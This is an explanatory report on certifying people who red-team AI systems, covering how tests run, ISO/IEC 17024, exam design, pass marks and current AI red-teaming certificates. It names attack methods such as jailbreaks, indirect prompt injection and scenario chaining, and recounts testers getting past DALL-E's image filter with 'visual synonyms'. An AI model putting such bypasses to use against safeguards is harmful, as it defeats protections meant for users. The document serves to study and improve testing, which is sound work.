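# Certifying People Who Test AI Systems for Safety and Security

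## What AI testers do and what a certificate says about them

An AI tester looks for safety or security flaws in an AI system by attacking it or by measuring what it can and will do. Much of this work is called red teaming, which means testing a system by acting as an adversary or by deliberately provoking harmful behaviour. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces the term to the US military, which by the 1960s was using it in exercises that modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour. The term later spread to computer security, and from there to AI companies. The US executive order on AI of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, mentions red teaming eight times.

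When a tester reports no serious flaws in an AI system, the buyer cannot tell from the report whether the system is sound or the tester missed something. One proposed remedy is certification, in which a body examines the tester and states that this named person has met its requirements. How useful that statement can be depends first on what the testing involves.

### One test from start to finish

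Suppose a bank hires outside testers before releasing a chatbot that can answer customers' questions, look up their balances and move money between their accounts.

Before testing starts, the bank and the testers agree in writing which systems may be tested, on which dates, and whom to call if something breaks. Written permission matters because breaking into a computer system without it is a crime in most countries. If the bank rents its model from an AI company, the testers may need that company's consent as well. All of this would be familiar to a penetration tester, who breaks into computer systems with the owner's authorisation to report their weaknesses, but the scope of an AI test is harder to define. Feffer and colleagues list questions to settle first: which version of the model is under test, which safeguards are already switched on, how much risk is acceptable, and whether the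 aim is to illustrate a few flaws, find a broad range of them or assess one in particular. The answers determine who should be on the team. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI prioritised natural sciences, cybersecurity and power-seeking behaviour for its language model GPT-4, while disinformation and bias mattered more for its image generator DALL-E 3.

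Next, the testers need a place where their attacks can do no real harm. For the bank, that means a copy of the chatbot connected to dummy accounts and cut off from live systems, so that a successful attack moves no real money. Penetration testers often work on copies too. Testing AI also requires deciding how finished the copy should be. Testing a model without its safety measures shows the underlying risk, but Ahmad and colleagues note that such early versions are harder to use and that the findings may be obsolete by release. Testing the released product shows exactly what customers encounter, but only after they have started using it.

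Testers next try to draw out what the system can do, a step with no close counterpart in a penetration test. No specification lists everything a large language model can do, so its developers find out by trying. For instance, before OpenAI released its o1 models, scientists helped it evaluate how well the models could develop protocols for biological experiments. The bank's testers would want to know whether the chatbot can plan a chain of transfers or write a convincing letter in the bank's name. A tester who prompts the system poorly will wrongly conclude that it lacks an ability, and no error message will reveal the mistake.

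The testers then attack the model. They try jailbreaks, which are wordings that get a model past its own safety rules, and indirect prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a document that the model will read. *Reality Check* (2025) adds "scenario chaining", where the harmful behaviour appears only after several exchanges. Some attacks need no programming. Testers of DALL-E got round its block on sexual images with "visual synonyms", descriptions of innocent things that look like the forbidden ones, and OpenAI strengthened its defences before release. Testers can also use software to generate thousands of attacks. Working conditions strongly affect what testers find. In one exercise that Feffer and colleagues examined, people working against the clock kept returning to the same type of harm because it was easy to produce, and left other risks unexplored.

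AI tests differ most from penetration tests in how they are graded. A penetration tester can usually repeat a working break-in, but a language model may refuse a request nine times and comply on the tenth. Suppose one attack succeeds on 5% of attempts, each independent of the last. A tester who tries it once has a 95% chance of missing the flaw. Twenty tries will find it with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, and reaching 95% takes about sixty. The result therefore depends on the tester's patience and budget as well as skill. Testers commonly report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that draw a forbidden response. In *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security*, Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) warn that this rate is specific to one session and may not reproduce. They add that a banking chatbot's rate will mislead if the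 attacks have nothing to do with banking. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) discusses the more basic question of when such rates count as measurements of a system's safety.

Someone must also judge how bad each response is. Penetration testers have shared scales for this, such as the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. OpenAI's testers typically rate each finding, for example as low, medium or high, and note how they arrived at the rating. It takes a biologist to tell whether an answer about a pathogen is dangerous or merely textbook material, and someone who knows the country to tell whether a remark about an election is inflammatory. Many testers lack this knowledge. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), most red teamers employed by companies have limited proficiency in linguistic, sociocultural, historical, legal or ethical matters.

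At the end, the testers write up each finding, usually as the exact prompt and the model's response, with a category and a risk level. The bank fixes what it can and the testers try again. A penetration tester can often check a fix by rerunning the old attack, but AI testers have to do more, because a model that has learned to refuse one wording may still accept a similar one, and any later change to the system may reopen the flaw. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that red teaming has to run in cycles. Feffer and colleagues looked at six publicly reported exercises and found no standard for disclosure. Only half made specific examples of harmful output public, though one of those included a full set of 38,961 attacks.

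### The case for qualifying testers

In *Securing the Future of GenAI*, written after a workshop of policy and technology experts at Google, Christodorescu, Craven and colleagues (2024) argue that people who red-team AI systems should have to prove their skill. They draw on the example of the US military, where service members must demonstrate their knowledge before anyone entrusts them with a weapon. They argue that a buyer learns little from hearing that a model "was red-teamed successfully" without knowing how thorough the exercise was. They therefore call for standardised benchmarks and a way to qualify the experts who do the testing. Each qualification would cover a specific skill, such as red teaming video models, and experts' skills would be continuously assessed.

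This argument from analogy is weakest where it compares AI to a rifle, because an army knows what its rifle does and can write the training manual accordingly. Christodorescu and colleagues concede that AI is still changing and that global standards do not yet exist, but they think waiting until the technology is ready would be a mistake, since people will need time to work out learning objectives and set up the organisations responsible. That is a fair reason to start the work early, but it is not evidence that qualified testers find more flaws.

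### Certificates, licences and accreditation

A person described as "qualified" may hold any of several different documents. A certificate in the strict sense records a certification, which is a body's statement that a named person has met its requirements, usually by passing an exam. A certificate of attendance records only that someone took part in a course, and may be issued without checking what they learned. A licence comes from a government and is legally required to do the work, whereas people without a certificate can still compete with those who have one. "Credential" covers all of these, as well as university degrees.

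Accreditation is a formal judgement that an organisation, such as a testing firm, a laboratory or a certifying body, is competent for a stated task. IAS, for example, accredits bodies that certify people. Its *ISO IEC 17024 Transition Policy* (2026) requires them to move to the new edition of the standard, because accreditations to the old edition lose their international recognition after 27 March 2029. An accredited certificate therefore means that a certifier has examined the tester and that an accreditor, which may never have met the tester, has examined the certifier.

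That standard is ISO/IEC 17024, which the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission publish for bodies that certify people in any occupation. ISO (2026) defines competence as the "ability to apply knowledge and skills to achieve intended results" and a certificate as an attestation that the person has fulfilled the certification requirements. Fulfilling the requirements is not the same as being competent, so a certificate is useful to the extent that the requirements are a good measure of competence.

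The enquiry draft that ISO (2025) circulated in February 2025 sets out how a certification body should get from the job to the certificate. The published edition keeps the same clause headings for schemes, exams, decisions and recertification. Under the draft, the body must carry out a job analysis, in which it identifies the tasks that make up successful performance, works out what competence each task needs, and confirms that the exam content matches. Subject experts must take part, and no interested party may predominate. Different versions of the exam must be comparable in content and difficulty, and the body must periodically check that the exam is still fair, valid and reliable. Whoever decides on a certificate must not have trained or examined the candidate. The certificate must show its scope and expiry date, and anyone may ask the body whether a person's certificate is current.

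The final draft, which ISO (2025) put to a vote that November, also covers financial interests. Under it, offering both training and certification "constitutes a threat to impartiality". The draft allows a body to do both, but requires it to document the threat, show that it has eliminated or minimised the threat, and keep trainers from examining their own trainees unless it can demonstrate adequate controls.

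The standard does not specify what an AI tester should know, whether the exam should involve a working system, or what score is enough to pass. The new edition has a clause on artificial intelligence, but it governs certifiers who use AI in their own process. The certification body also partly defines validity, which in the final draft means evidence that an assessment measures what it is intended to measure, "as defined by the certification scheme". A scheme whose declared purpose was to test knowledge of attack terminology could meet that definition with a good vocabulary quiz, although the body would have to reconcile that purpose with its job analysis. No clause in the enquiry draft requires a body to check whether certificate holders do better work on the job than people without the certificate.

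### A job without an agreed description

Job analysis assumes that people agree on what the job involves. In 2024 Feffer and colleagues looked for such agreement about AI red teaming in the six exercises, a broad survey of the research literature and public comments to the US standards agency NIST. They found no consensus on its scope, structure or assessment criteria. Exercises differed in their purpose (often vague), what they tested, who did the testing and with what resources, and what happened afterwards. Some teams consisted of handpicked specialists, some of crowdworkers, and some of other language models. They wrote that red teaming may be valuable as a "big-tent idea", but that presenting it as a cure for every risk verges on security theatre.

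Later work has not settled the matter. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* gives a working definition of AI red teaming as structured testing to identify flaws and vulnerabilities in AI systems, which is close to the wording of the 2023 executive order. It also reports that there is still no consensus, but it bases this on earlier literature, which makes it weaker support than new evidence would be. *Organization Matters* (2025) provides new evidence from interviews with practitioners. Those at outsourcing firms described their work as simulating an adversary to detect technical risks, while several others stressed catching harmful content before release. One of the latter, an expert in risk management, compared the work to content moderation done in advance. A penetration-testing exam would suit the first group far better than the second.

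*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) finds that existing red teaming practices share an aim, a comprehensive view of everything that could go wrong with a system, but says that the field "lacks a coherent theoretical foundation". *Comparison requires valid measurement* (January 2026) describes the term "red teaming" as overly broad and confines its detailed argument to jailbreaking. Standards bodies may yet provide a formal definition. In April 2025, ISO registered a project on red teaming AI systems, numbered 42119-7, whose scope includes definitions and terminology. In August 2026, the German standards institute DIN still listed it as an "approved work item" (AWI) on its project page, *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*.

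AI testers can still be certified. ISO/IEC 17024 ties every certificate to a stated scope, so a body could certify only the ability to jailbreak text chatbots. But a buyer who reads "certified AI red teamer" may assume that the holder can also judge a model's answer about a pathogen, which that certificate would not show.

### From exam score to prevented failure

A bank that hires a tester because of a certificate assumes that the exam measured the tester's competence, that the tester can apply that competence to the bank's own chatbot by its deadline, and that good testing leads to fewer severe failures after release. Each assumption can be false even if the others are true. The tester may have memorised leaked exam questions. A skilled tester may get only two days and no access to the version the bank will release. The bank may receive an excellent report and release the chatbot without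 fixing the problems it describes.

Reliability and predictive validity, two ideas from the study of testing, help in checking the early links. Reliability is the degree to which a person would get the same result if tested again. An exam is unreliable if it passes a candidate on Monday but would have failed the same candidate on Tuesday. Predictive validity is how well a test result forecasts later performance. A bakery that gives every applicant a trial shift can check a year later whether the people who did well in the trial now bake better bread. Researchers often express predictive validity as a correlation, a number that is 0 when the trial gives no indication of later work and 1 when the two rise in exact step.

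A tester's exam score can correlate weakly with the failures the tester prevents, even when each stage between them correlates moderately with the next. If each stage affects only the next one, and does so linearly, the correlations multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that the correlation is 0.6 between exam score and competence, 0.5 between competence and the quality of the work, and 0.3 between that quality and the failures prevented. The exam score then correlates with prevented failures at 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.09. By the usual formula for sample size, a study would need to follow nearly a thousand testers to have a good chance of distinguishing that correlation from zero.

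## How a certification exam is built and its pass mark set

The correlation of 0.6 between exam score and competence in that calculation was invented. A real exam's correlation depends on how its makers choose the content, write the questions and decide who passes. ISC2, the nonprofit behind the CISSP certificate for security professionals, is now making those decisions for an AI security exam. On 15 July 2026, ISC2 (2026) announced that it was developing the certification and asked for volunteers. By late October, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026), 10,000 volunteers had contributed through surveys, the certificate did not yet have a name, and ISC2 wanted 3,000 people to sit a trial exam in December. If the trial goes well, the exam will open in the first quarter of 2027, perhaps as early as January.

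ISC2 intends its forthcoming certificate mainly for people who secure the design, deployment and maintenance of AI systems, and testing takes up only part of one of the exam's six domains. A body that wanted to certify only testers would still have to go through similar steps. *Testing in the Professions* (Davis-Becker and Buckendahl, 2017) sets out much the same order of steps for credentialing exams in any field.

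### From the job to the questions

Exam makers start with a job analysis, a study of what the work involves. ISC2 (2024) describes this process for its existing certificates. Volunteer experts meet to review the current exam outline, remove obsolete tasks and add new ones. ISC2 then surveys certificate holders, who rate how important each task is and how often it comes up. A second group of experts uses the ratings to decide the final outline and the number of questions on each task.

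The AI certificate had no holders to survey, so ISC2 invited both members and non-members. It scheduled the first workshops for August in Alexandria (Virginia), London and Singapore. According to ISC2's *Members at the Center of Building Our AI Security Certification* (2026), the planned topics included prompt injection, data poisoning (tampering with the data a model learns from), model extraction (copying a model by querying it) and excessive agency (giving an AI system more power to act than its task requires).

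The way a body combines the ratings can push rare but serious tasks out of an exam. Suppose AI testers rate each task from 1 to 5 and the body multiplies importance by frequency. Trying known jailbreaks, rated 3 for importance and 5 for frequency, scores 15. Checking whether a model gives useful help with a biological weapon, rated 5 for importance and 1 for frequency, scores 5. If the body allots questions in proportion to these scores, the exam would have three times as many questions on the jailbreak task as on the weapon task. A body that notices this problem can give importance more weight.

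The resulting outline lists domains and their weights. ISC2's six AI domains are fundamentals; governance, ethics, risk and compliance; data, privacy and model security; architecture, engineering and access management; operations and incident response; and threats, testing and lifecycle management. A new job analysis can change the weights noticeably. When ISC2 revised its entry-level certificate, Certified in Cybersecurity, in 2026, it gave governance and risk their own domain, worth 17.3% of the exam (ISC2, 2026). That would be about 13 questions on a 75-question exam.

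Volunteers then write and review the questions. ISC2's exam for security managers, for example, gives candidates three hours to answer 125 questions, which mix multiple choice with what ISC2's *ISSMP Certification Exam Outline* calls "advanced item types". *Development of Certification Exam Test Questions*, an article about exams in occupational safety, acknowledges that many practitioners in that field object to awarding a credential based on a multiple-choice test, but says that such tests are quick to score and score everyone's answers the same way.

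A multiple-choice question can test more than vocabulary. In an exam for AI testers, candidates might have to work out how likely a tester is to miss an attack in ten tries if it succeeds on 5% of attempts. The answer is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, and a candidate who has only memorised definitions will probably get it wrong. A correct answer doesn't show whether the candidate would make the extra attempts when close to a deadline. Practical exams, in which candidates attack a working system, come closer to showing that.

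### When present practice is a poor guide

Raymond, in *Job Analysis, Practice Analysis, and the Content of Credentialing Examinations*, writes that credentialing tests verify the knowledge, skills and abilities "deemed necessary for work in a profession". In a job analysis, the people who decide what is necessary are mostly those already doing the work. This is sensible in an old trade. A survey of electricians, for example, would show that they check whether a wire is live before touching it, a habit learned from a long history of accidents.

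AI testing has no such history, and some of its common habits may be bad ones. Suppose most testers try each attack only once. In a survey, they would rate repeated attempts as infrequent and perhaps unimportant, so the exam would hardly cover them, and newly certified testers could go on missing flaws that appear on one attempt in twenty. Surveying more people would not fix this, because a larger survey would measure what testers do more precisely without showing whether it works.

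Question writers may add to the conservatism. ISACA, which certifies information security managers, tells its writers to test knowledge of "established process". ISC2's Casey Marks, now its chief operating officer, said in a 2021 webinar that exams should not be "bleeding edge", because every candidate should have a fair chance to answer correctly. This is fair to candidates, but it means exams may not cover the newest techniques, which attackers are free to use.

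Respondents may also have different jobs in mind, as the practitioners in *Organization Matters* did. In October, ISC2's chief executive, Scott Beale, said that a bank and a hospital still describe jobs combining AI and cybersecurity very differently, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ISC2 Launches Cyber-AI Workforce Coalition to Address the Future of AI* (2026). An exam outline that averages answers from both may fit neither. In Network World's *ISC2 seeks input from IT pros for AI security certification*, Marks described AI security as becoming both a basic expectation for every security role and a separate specialism.

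Building an exam is also slow. ISC2 (2021) put its whole process at 15 months or more, with six to nine for job analysis, two or three for matching the results to the exam's content, and four to six for writing questions. The 2023 executive order on AI lasted less than 15 months, so an exam begun on the day the order was signed could have included a question about it that was out of date by the time the exam launched.

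ISC2 is moving much faster this time, with about five months between the announcement and the trial planned for December. In July, Axios' *New credential aims to measure AI security skills* (2026) reported that ISC2 hoped to start the trial in early 2027, later than the date now planned. A short schedule keeps the content current but leaves less time to review and rewrite questions.

Job analysis can look ahead as well as back. In ISC2's *Q and A Advancing AI Security Together* (2026), two of its exam managers explain that they also ask volunteers which new responsibilities are emerging. A certifying body could also show its experts data on which testing methods find flaws that assessors already know about. It would then have a reason to include a good practice that few testers follow.

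### What a trial exam can establish

Volunteers answer the draft questions in a trial exam so that the certifier can see which ones work. Splunk (2022), a software company that issues its own certificates, checks how hard each question is, whether it separates strong candidates from weak ones, whether the results are reliable, and whether the questions measure the intended ability.

Suppose ISC2 ranks its 3,000 volunteers by total score and compares the top thousand with the bottom thousand. If 80% of the top group and 45% of the bottom group answer a question correctly, the question helps distinguish stronger candidates from weaker ones. If the figures are 50% and 60%, something is wrong. The answer key may be mistaken, or the wording may mislead people who know the subject well. A question that everyone answers correctly does not affect the ranking.

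The certifier can estimate reliability from a single sitting by comparing candidates' scores on two halves of the exam. If people who do well on the odd-numbered questions also do well on the even-numbered ones, their results depend little on which questions they got. This method misses some sources of error, such as a bad night's sleep, which would lower a candidate's scores on both halves.

To check whether a question is fair, the certifier compares people who have the same total score but differ in, for example, first language. If native English speakers do much better on the question than others with the same total, it may be testing English, so experts review it and decide whether to keep it. Three thousand volunteers are plenty for judging a question overall, but a group that makes up 2% of them has only 60 members, so a gap of ten percentage points could easily be due to chance. Volunteers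 also differ from later candidates, who will have studied for the exam and must pass it to get a certificate.

Marks said the trial should provide evidence on whether the exam measures AI security competence "reliably, fairly and defensibly", Infosecurity Magazine reports. The trial can provide good evidence on reliability and some on fairness. It is harder to show that the exam measures competence, because the statistics mostly compare answers with other answers. An exam of only vocabulary questions could be highly reliable and still pass someone who had never got a chatbot to break its rules.

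To learn whether high scorers do better work, ISC2 would have to track the volunteers' work after the trial and compare it with their scores, for instance by counting the flaws they find. That would take a year or more, and the planned launch is at most a few months after the trial. ISC2 could still keep the December scores and check them later. Those scores would be unusually useful because they would include people who fell below the pass mark, and employers may be less willing to hire such people once the certificate exists.

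### Setting the pass mark

At ISC2, a panel of volunteer experts discusses the minimum competence that the certificate requires and rates the difficulty of each question, with guidance from a psychometrician (a specialist in measuring abilities). ISC2 combines the ratings into a recommended pass mark, and a committee of its board members makes the final decision.

In the Angoff method, named after the psychologist William Angoff, each judge imagines a candidate who is only just good enough to deserve the certificate and estimates the chance that this person would answer each question correctly. The certifier averages the judges' estimates for each question and adds up the averages. The total is the score the judges expect from a borderline candidate, and it becomes the pass mark.

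Here are invented estimates from four judges for a five-question exam for AI testers:

| Question | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Judge D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Recognise an indirect prompt injection | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2. Spot signs of poisoned training data | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 3. Choose safe permissions for a banking chatbot | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
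| 4. Work out how many times to repeat an attack | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 5. Rate the severity of a harmful answer | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Expected score out of 5 | 3.45 | 4.00 | 3.10 | 3.45 | 3.50 |

The panel expects 3.5 correct answers out of 5, so the pass mark is 70%. On a 100-question exam with similar ratings, candidates would need 70 correct answers. Judge B alone would have set the mark at 80% and Judge C at 62%. Because the four judges disagreed so widely, their average has a standard error of almost 4 percentage points, and a different four could easily have arrived at 66% or 74%. With sixteen judges who disagreed as much, the standard error would fall below 2 points, which is one reason to use larger panels. The College Board, which runs exams that let American students earn university credit, uses panels of 15 to 20 lecturers, according to its *Setting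 Standards*.

Most of the disagreement about question 4 comes from Judge B, who may be imagining a better candidate than the other judges are. In modified versions of the method, judges discuss their differences and can change their estimates. Some certifiers also show them the trial results. Under the *Exam Development Policy* of SISA, another security certifier, the panel reviews these results before it decides. If only 30% of trial candidates answered question 4 correctly, Judge B might well lower the 80% estimate.

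The trial results used for that correction show what current practitioners know, but a buyer wants to know whether a tester is good enough. If most testers cannot work out how often to repeat an attack, and the panel lowers its estimates to match, it will certify people who cannot do it either. The job analysis may already have brought poor practice into the exam's content, and this correction can build it into the pass mark as well.

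ISC2 reports results on a scale from 0 to 1,000, with 700 as the pass mark. Because some versions of an exam are slightly harder than others, ISC2 converts the raw scores so that 700 represents the same standard on all of them. The pass mark therefore does not mean that candidates must answer 70% of the questions correctly.

ISC2 also lets a strong result in one domain make up for a weak one in another. Suppose its six AI domains counted equally and the pass mark were 70% of the answers. A candidate who scored 80% in five domains and 20% in the sixth, which covers threats, testing and lifecycle management, would average 70% and pass. That may be acceptable for someone who designs secure systems, but a bank that relied on the certificate to hire that person to attack its chatbot would be badly misled. A certificate for AI testers could avoid this by requiring a minimum score in the testing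 domain.

### How often the exam will be wrong

Even a well-placed pass mark will pass or fail some people wrongly, because scores vary by chance. The California State Personnel Board's *Summary of the Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* says that "no single examinee is completely consistent". A candidate may happen to get questions on familiar topics, or guess well. In psychometrics, a person's true score is the average they would get over many equivalent exams, and the standard error of measurement is the typical distance between one result and that average.

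On an exam with a pass mark of 70 and a standard error of 4, a candidate whose true score is 68 should fail, but will pass if measurement error adds at least 2 points, or half a standard error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, that happens about 31% of the time. A candidate with a true score of 72 will fail equally often.

A good exam can have a standard error of 4 points. The standard error equals the standard deviation of candidates' scores multiplied by √(1 − reliability), so a standard deviation of 10 points and a reliability of 0.84 give 10 × √0.16 = 4. Doubling the number of questions would cut the chance of a lucky pass from 31% to about 24%, if the new questions are as good as the old. Retakes raise that chance. Someone with a true score of 68 who learns nothing between attempts has about a 67% chance of passing at least one of three.

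A buyer sees only the people who passed, and the share of them who are competent depends heavily on who took the exam. Suppose 1,000 people sit it, 30% of them are competent, and the exam sorts 85% of each group correctly. Of the 300 competent candidates, 255 pass. Of the 700 others, 105 pass. About 71% of the 360 certificate holders are therefore competent. The certificate raises the buyer's chance of getting a competent tester from 30% to 71%, but nearly three in ten holders are not competent.

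If 60% of the candidates had been competent, 89% of those who passed the same exam would have been competent. Entry requirements can therefore matter as much as the questions. ISC2 will require four years of paid experience in cybersecurity or AI-related fields, at least two of them in cybersecurity, and one year in two or more of the exam's domains. Candidates can instead hold the CISSP or one of several other ISC2 certificates. The rule is based on the assumption that experience in cybersecurity makes people better at testing AI, and whether it raises the share of competent candidates depends on whether that is true.

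The certifier could also raise the pass mark. Suppose that under a stricter mark 70% of the competent candidates passed and only 5% of the others did. Of the original thousand candidates, 210 competent people and 35 others would get certificates, so 86% of holders would be competent. But the exam would turn away 90 competent people instead of 45. For a job in which a missed flaw can be very expensive, buyers may prefer the stricter mark, at least if enough testers remain to do the work.

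All these figures depend on knowing who is competent. There is no agreed way yet to tell whether an AI tester is competent, so a certifier can estimate how consistent its exam is much more easily than how often its pass or fail decisions are correct.

### Monitoring after launch

Once an exam is in use, the certifier has to keep checking it. A question that suddenly becomes easy may have leaked. New versions need the same statistical adjustment as the first ones. ISC2 normally repeats the job analysis every three years, or sooner if the field shifts, and runs short surveys every two months in between to pick up new tools and methods. Three years would be far too long for AI testers, and much would depend on how quickly the certifier turned survey answers into new questions.

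Outsiders may see little of this checking. CompTIA's *Exam Development* classes all exam content, results data and analyses as highly confidential, and rules out disclosing pass rates to anyone outside. CompTIA explains that people could misread a single figure, and that its scores serve only to identify minimal competence in a job role. The questions need to stay secret, but without reliability figures and pass rates a buyer cannot do even the rough calculations above.

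The final draft of the ISO standard treats offering both training and certification as a threat to impartiality that the certifying body must manage. On 16 November 2026, a month before the planned trial of its AI exam, ISC2 (2026) launched an AI Security Academy to build security professionals' skills. If the academy's students later pass at a higher rate than other candidates, they may have become better at securing AI, or the course may resemble the exam. CompTIA, which also sells both training and certification, has separate groups of experts create its courses and its exams.

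## Practical exams and the certificates now sold to AI testers

ISC2's AI exam will not open until 2027, but several other organisations already sell certificates to testers. One of their exams lasts an hour, while another gives candidates a day to break into a simulated company and a second day to write up how they did it.

### Who certifies what

Three of the five certificates compared here are about attacking AI systems. Learn Prompting's AI Red Teaming Professional Certification (AIRTP+) covers prompt injection, jailbreaking and defences against them. EC-Council's Certified Offensive AI Security Professional (COASP) covers a wider range of attacks, including poisoning a model's training data and stealing the model. OffSec AI Red Teamer (OSAI), from the security training company OffSec, tests candidates on attacking a corporate network that contains AI systems.

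The Offensive AI Analyst certificate (GOAA), from the certifying body GIAC, mostly tests whether people can use AI to attack other things, such as by writing phishing emails or faking someone's voice. It covers getting past a language model's guardrails mainly as a step in making malware. A bank that wants someone to attack its chatbot would do better to look for GIAC's AI Penetration Tester certificate (GAIPT), which goes on general sale on 9 February 2027. Until then, people can buy it only with a course.

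CompTIA's *SecAI+* is for people who defend AI systems or use AI in cyber defence. Securing AI systems makes up 40% of the exam, and governance, risk and compliance account for 19%. None of the exam's four domains is mainly about attacking AI.

Governing or auditing AI is a different job again. An auditor might check that the bank has a policy for testing its chatbot and that someone followed it, without ever trying a jailbreak. EC-Council has a separate exam in responsible AI governance and ethics. GIAC's AI Platform Security certificate covers the ability to "audit and secure" AI applications, according to *SEC536*, a course page from GIAC's training affiliate, SANS. Neither certificate is good evidence that the holder can get past a chatbot's safeguards.

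Most of the details in the table come from the issuers. For SecAI+, two training companies' guides were used: ACI Learning's *CompTIA SecAI+* lists the price, and New Horizons' *CompTIA SecAI+ Certification* gives the renewal terms. SANS's *SEC595* gives GIAC's general renewal terms, and OffSec's *AI-300* lists OSAI's price.

| | AIRTP+ | COASP | OSAI | GOAA | SecAI+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Attack language models and assess defences | Attack models, data and AI applications | Break into a network through AI and ordinary flaws | Use AI for phishing, malware and hacking | Secure AI, use it in defence, govern it |
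| Format | Hands-on questions and challenges | 65 multiple-choice and 5 practical questions | 8 scored machines and a report | 56 questions, multiple-choice and hands-on | Up to 60 questions, multiple-choice and performance-based |
| Length | 24 hours | 6 hours | 24 hours, plus 24 for the report | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| Pass mark | Not found | 60–85%, depending on the version | 75 points out of 100 | 67% | 600 on a scale of 100–900 |
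| Price | $299, or $1,199 with course | Varies by seller, plus a $100 application fee | Course from $1,749 | Not found | $359 |
| Prerequisites | None listed | Two years in information security, or official training | Not found | None listed | None, but experience recommended |
| Renewal | Not found | Not found | Not found | 36 continuing education credits or a retake | Every three years, by continuing education |
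| AI help in the exam | Not found | Not found | Encouraged | Outside AI tools banned | Not found |
| Evidence that scores predict later work | None found | None found | None found | None found | None found |

The bottom row matters most to a buyer. GIAC set GOAA's pass mark through a standard-setting study, and SANS says a psychometrician evaluates all of GIAC's exams. EC-Council tries out each version of its exams on a sample group. These are good practices, but none of the five issuers' exam pages includes a reliability figure or a comparison of candidates' scores with their later work.

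GIAC based GOAA on the objectives of a SANS course, so the exam will share any gaps in the course unless GIAC also checked those objectives against what the job requires. EC-Council publishes two different ranges for COASP's pass mark. The one in the table comes from its certification site, while its training page, *Certified Offensive AI Security Professional*, gives 70–80%.

### From multiple choice to working systems

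All five certificates involve at least some practical work, which used to be uncommon in cybersecurity certificates. Morris, Spires and colleagues (2024) examined 339 certificates in a discussion paper for NICE, a US government programme on cybersecurity education. They took the certificates from a public list and judged for themselves whether each was for beginners, intermediates or experts. They reported that fewer than 10% had an exam that included a simulation, lab or other demonstration of skill. The share was about 4% at beginner level, 9% at intermediate level and 5% at expert level. They wrote the paper in May 2023, so it describes an earlier market.

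In the same paper, Morris and colleagues also report that 31% of expert-level certificates had performance-based questions. This probably differs from the reported 5% because the two sets of percentages have different denominators. Fourteen beginner certificates had such questions, which is 13.3% of the 105 beginner certificates, a figure also given in the paper, but only about 4% of all 339 certificates. At expert level, 31% of 44 certificates is again about 14, or 4% of the total, which only roughly matches the reported 5%. Morris and colleagues do not explain the difference.

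If this reading is right, the three small percentages are shares of the same total and add up to about 18% of certificates using performance assessment, so "less than 10%" was too low. The 18% figure also fits better with another result in the paper, that four of the 25 certificates (16%) on a list approved by the US Department of Defense had performance-based questions.

Practical certificate exams matter more when employers don't set hands-on tests of their own. Morris and colleagues surveyed 60 alumni of one college, and 76% said their organisation did not set a hands-on task when interviewing candidates. The sample is small and self-selected. Still, a certificate exam may be the only time anyone independent watches a tester work before a client hires them.

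### What hands-on exams measure

In a practical exam, candidates have to think of an attack, carry it out, notice whether it worked and decide when to try something else, whereas in a multiple-choice exam they have to recognise the right answer from a list.

OSAI shows how much of the job an exam can include. OffSec gives each candidate a simulated company network of ten machines, six of which form two chains of three. The candidate breaks into the first machine of a chain from outside and uses it to reach the next. Both chains end at the domain controller, the server that manages the company's user accounts. Another machine with an AI flaw is outside the chains, and the last two have no deliberate flaws. Candidates must then document every command and result, with screenshots, and lose points if the report is incomplete.

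The scoring makes it hard to pass on conventional hacking skills alone. Machines with an AI flaw are worth 15 points each, those with a conventional flaw 10, and the domain controller 5. For the total to be 100, there must be five AI machines and two conventional ones. A candidate who breaks into both conventional machines, the domain controller and three AI machines gets 70 points and fails, so passing requires breaking into at least four AI machines.

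COASP gives much less assurance of practical skill. EC-Council's *Certified Offensive AI Security Professional (COASP) Exam Blueprint* lists only 5 practical questions out of 70, one for each domain. If all questions count equally, someone who gets every practical question wrong can still score 93%, well above the highest pass mark. The practical questions may count for more, but the blueprint does not make this clear. It gives the same 8% weight to a topic with seven multiple-choice questions and to another with seven multiple-choice questions and a practical one.

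The disadvantage of OSAI's approach is that luck affects the score more, because the exam has few tasks. Suppose a candidate can solve 75% of all the tasks that an exam might contain. If the tasks are independent and count equally, the candidate's score will typically differ from 75% by about 15 percentage points on an exam with eight tasks, and by less than 6 on an exam with sixty. The real difference is smaller, because breaking into a machine takes many steps and is much stronger evidence of skill than one multiple-choice answer. But the chains increase the influence of luck, because a candidate who gets stuck on the first machine may never reach the other two. A candidate who makes no progress on one chain cannot pass OSAI, however well they do on the rest of the exam.

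Morris and colleagues also point out that practical assessments take a lot of work to create and run. Their example covers one of nearly 30 tasks in a cybersecurity role, and each of the others would need its own scenario and scoring rules. They ask whether another expert would score the same submission differently. A certifier could check this by having two examiners mark each report independently.

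### What they leave out

Even a day-long exam is short compared with many real tests. In April, the hacking training company Hack The Box announced a seven-day practical exam in *Be the human element in AI hacking with HTB COAE* (2026). It covers prompt injection, data poisoning and other attacks on machine learning. A week gives candidates time to pursue ideas that do not work at first. But the bank's testers would also have to work with its developers, wait for fixes and test the chatbot again. An OSAI candidate submits a report and never sees whether a fix works.

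Exam candidates also know that there is something to find. OSAI sensibly includes two secure machines, since a real network has plenty of those, but candidates know from the exam guide that there are exactly two. At the bank, nobody knows how many flaws the chatbot has, and a tester must decide when further searching is no longer worthwhile. Someone who can find flaws planted by an exam author may be less good at finding ones that no one has thought of. Known flaws do allow examiners to score candidates consistently, which is a large part of their appeal.

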